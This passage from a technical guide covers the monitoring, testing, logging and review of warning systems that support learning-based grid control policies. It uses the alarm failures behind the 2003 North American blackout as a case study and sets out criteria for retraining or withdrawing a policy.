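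If a faulty meter reports a line at 40% of its limit when the true figure is 95%, the reading gives the policy no reason to act and the warning system no reason to warn. The two appear to agree because both rely on the same wrong reading. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) found that even small measurement errors can mislead trained grid policies.

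In Hoppe and colleagues' design, one program detects violations, and the policy acts only if the detector finds one. Both use the same measurements, from just 10% of the connection points. If a problem doesn't show up in those measurements, the detector will miss it and the policy won't respond.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) lists signs of bad data that companies can check for, including values out of range, values that have stopped updating and values that someone has entered by hand. Operators must be able to see the quality of the data. A warning system needs these checks and a few more:

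| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Impossible value | Compare it with the equipment's possible range |
| Frozen value | Check when it last updated |
| Forgotten manual entry | Mark it on the display and give it an expiry time |
| Missing value | Show "unknown" instead of quietly reusing the last value |
| Plausible but false value | Compare it with a separate meter, or with the reading at the other end of the line |
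| Wrong switch position in the model | Calculate the power flows and compare them with the measured ones |

The last two checks matter most, because a value can be recent and within range but still wrong. They work only if the second source is independent, since two displays fed by one meter will always agree. Engineers can use the disturbed-input tests described earlier to find the most dangerous shared measurements, which are those where one fault can both cause a failure and suppress its warning.

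### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

A crashed warning system looks exactly like one with nothing to report. On 14 August 2003, this happened to the ordinary alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, on the afternoon of a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives the sequence:

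| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls while processing an alarm. No more alarms appear |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company telephones about a line that briefly tripped. FirstEnergy has no alarm for it, and its operator dismisses the report |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
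| 15:05 | The first of three major lines trips after touching a tree |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server. Its diagnostics show every program running, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | The other two lines trip |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | The cascade begins |

Operators took about an hour and a half to suspect the alarm software, as NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also notes. Most measurements were still arriving correctly, so operators could have checked the grid by hand if they had known the alarms had failed. Instead, they doubted correct reports from outside because they saw no alarms. Some paper charts kept scrolling with a flat line at the last valid reading, and apparently nobody noticed. The alarm failure was one cause of the blackout, along with untrimmed trees and a poor understanding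 of how weak the grid had become.

A second tool failed that afternoon at MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability on FirstEnergy's grid. Its state estimator, which combines measurements into a consistent picture of the grid, had the wrong status for a line. To fix the problem, an analyst switched off the estimator's automatic runs every five minutes, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. After someone noticed that the runs were off, the estimator had the wrong status for another line. MISO's early-warning calculations were effectively out of service from 12:15 until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

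Control-room tools still fail, though usually with less serious results. NERC counted 88 reported failures in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020, typically lasting about an hour. Narrower reporting rules may explain part of the decline. None of these failures cut off power to consumers, but 47% involved state estimation or contingency analysis, which a warning system may need for its own simulations.

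NERC's *TOP-010-1* now requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. The monitor can be a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence triggers a notice. According to the technical rationale, the monitor must not fail together with the software it monitors. In a more recent case, a communication failure between control centres caused a loss of monitoring and control. PJM (2025), which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, lists robust heartbeats among the lessons from that case.

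A simple heartbeat might not have been enough at 15:08, when FirstEnergy's server was running and its alarms were not. A better check tests the whole path:

1. Every five minutes, a separate computer sends the warning system a saved grid state that should produce a warning, marked as a test.
2. The computer checks that the warning reaches the operator's display software, which keeps it hidden.
3. It sends a safe state too, and checks that no warning appears.
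4. If either test fails twice in a row, the display changes to "WARNING SYSTEM NOT WORKING" with the time of the last successful test. This notice must not depend on the warning system's own server.

The display should always show when the system last checked the live grid, because the system could pass its test states while the live data are frozen. A restart should end with the same test and a call to the control room to confirm that the warning arrived. The backup should start from a clean state, because copying a stalled program would copy the fault too.

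### What to log

Engineers can replay a case only if they have kept enough of it. The log should contain:

- measurements, forecasts and switch positions as the two systems received them, with times and quality marks
- the versions of the policy, predictor, threshold and grid model
- every probability, including those below the threshold, and every warning that a cooldown blocked
- each recommendation, what the operator did, when and why
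- what happened afterwards, including line losses and automatic disconnections
- every period when the warning system was not working.

The operator can choose a reason, such as "failed my simulation" or "information by telephone", from a short list, to avoid having to write an explanation during an emergency.

### Reviewing a missed failure

After each missed failure, engineers should work through the possible causes in this order, because the early ones are quick to check and would make the later tests misleading:

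1. **Was the system running, and did its display work?** If not, repair the heartbeat as well as the fault.
2. **Were the data right?** Replay the case with corrected measurements. If a warning appears, the data checks need work.
3. **Did a rule block the warning?** The probability may have crossed the threshold during a cooldown, or stayed just below it. Any change to these settings needs a new test on other cases, or it will fit only this one.
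4. **Was the grid model out of date?** Correct it and replay again.
5. **Was there time for a warning?** If the failure began with a sudden line loss, check whether a contingency warning should have covered that line.
6. **Is this a new type of failure?** Simulate similar situations, add them to the training data and rebuild the predictor.

One missed failure is weak evidence of the overall miss rate. A warning system that misses 10% of failures has a 65% chance of missing at least one of the next ten. It has only a 7% chance of missing three or more, so three misses in ten would be a reasonable trigger for a full retest. Two misses with the same cause should be enough to justify a repair, regardless of the overall miss rate.

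### When to stop leaving the policy unchanged

Many of these findings call for repairs to the warning system alone. Others mean that the policy itself has to change or go:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| In replays, the grid does no better with the policy than without it | Withdraw the policy |
| The same kind of failure keeps returning, and operators can't prevent it even with a warning | Retrain, or block the policy in those situations |
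| Most failures now develop faster than operators can respond | Install a shield, or restrict the policy |
| A permanent change, such as a new line, keeps the policy outside its training conditions, and replays show more failures | Retrain on the new grid |
| After a rebuild, no threshold keeps both missed failures and the workload within their limits | Retrain or withdraw the policy |
| A retrained version does better scenario by scenario, and the gain justifies the cost of new tests | Replace the policy and its warning system together |
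| The weekly check shows that the supplier has changed the policy | Suspend it until both it and the warnings pass new tests |

The company should set the numerical limits before the policy goes into service, so that nobody is tempted to choose limits that excuse a failure. It should also name someone who can suspend the policy the same day a limit is crossed. Retraining may take months, and until it is finished, operators need to know which situations to handle without the policy.
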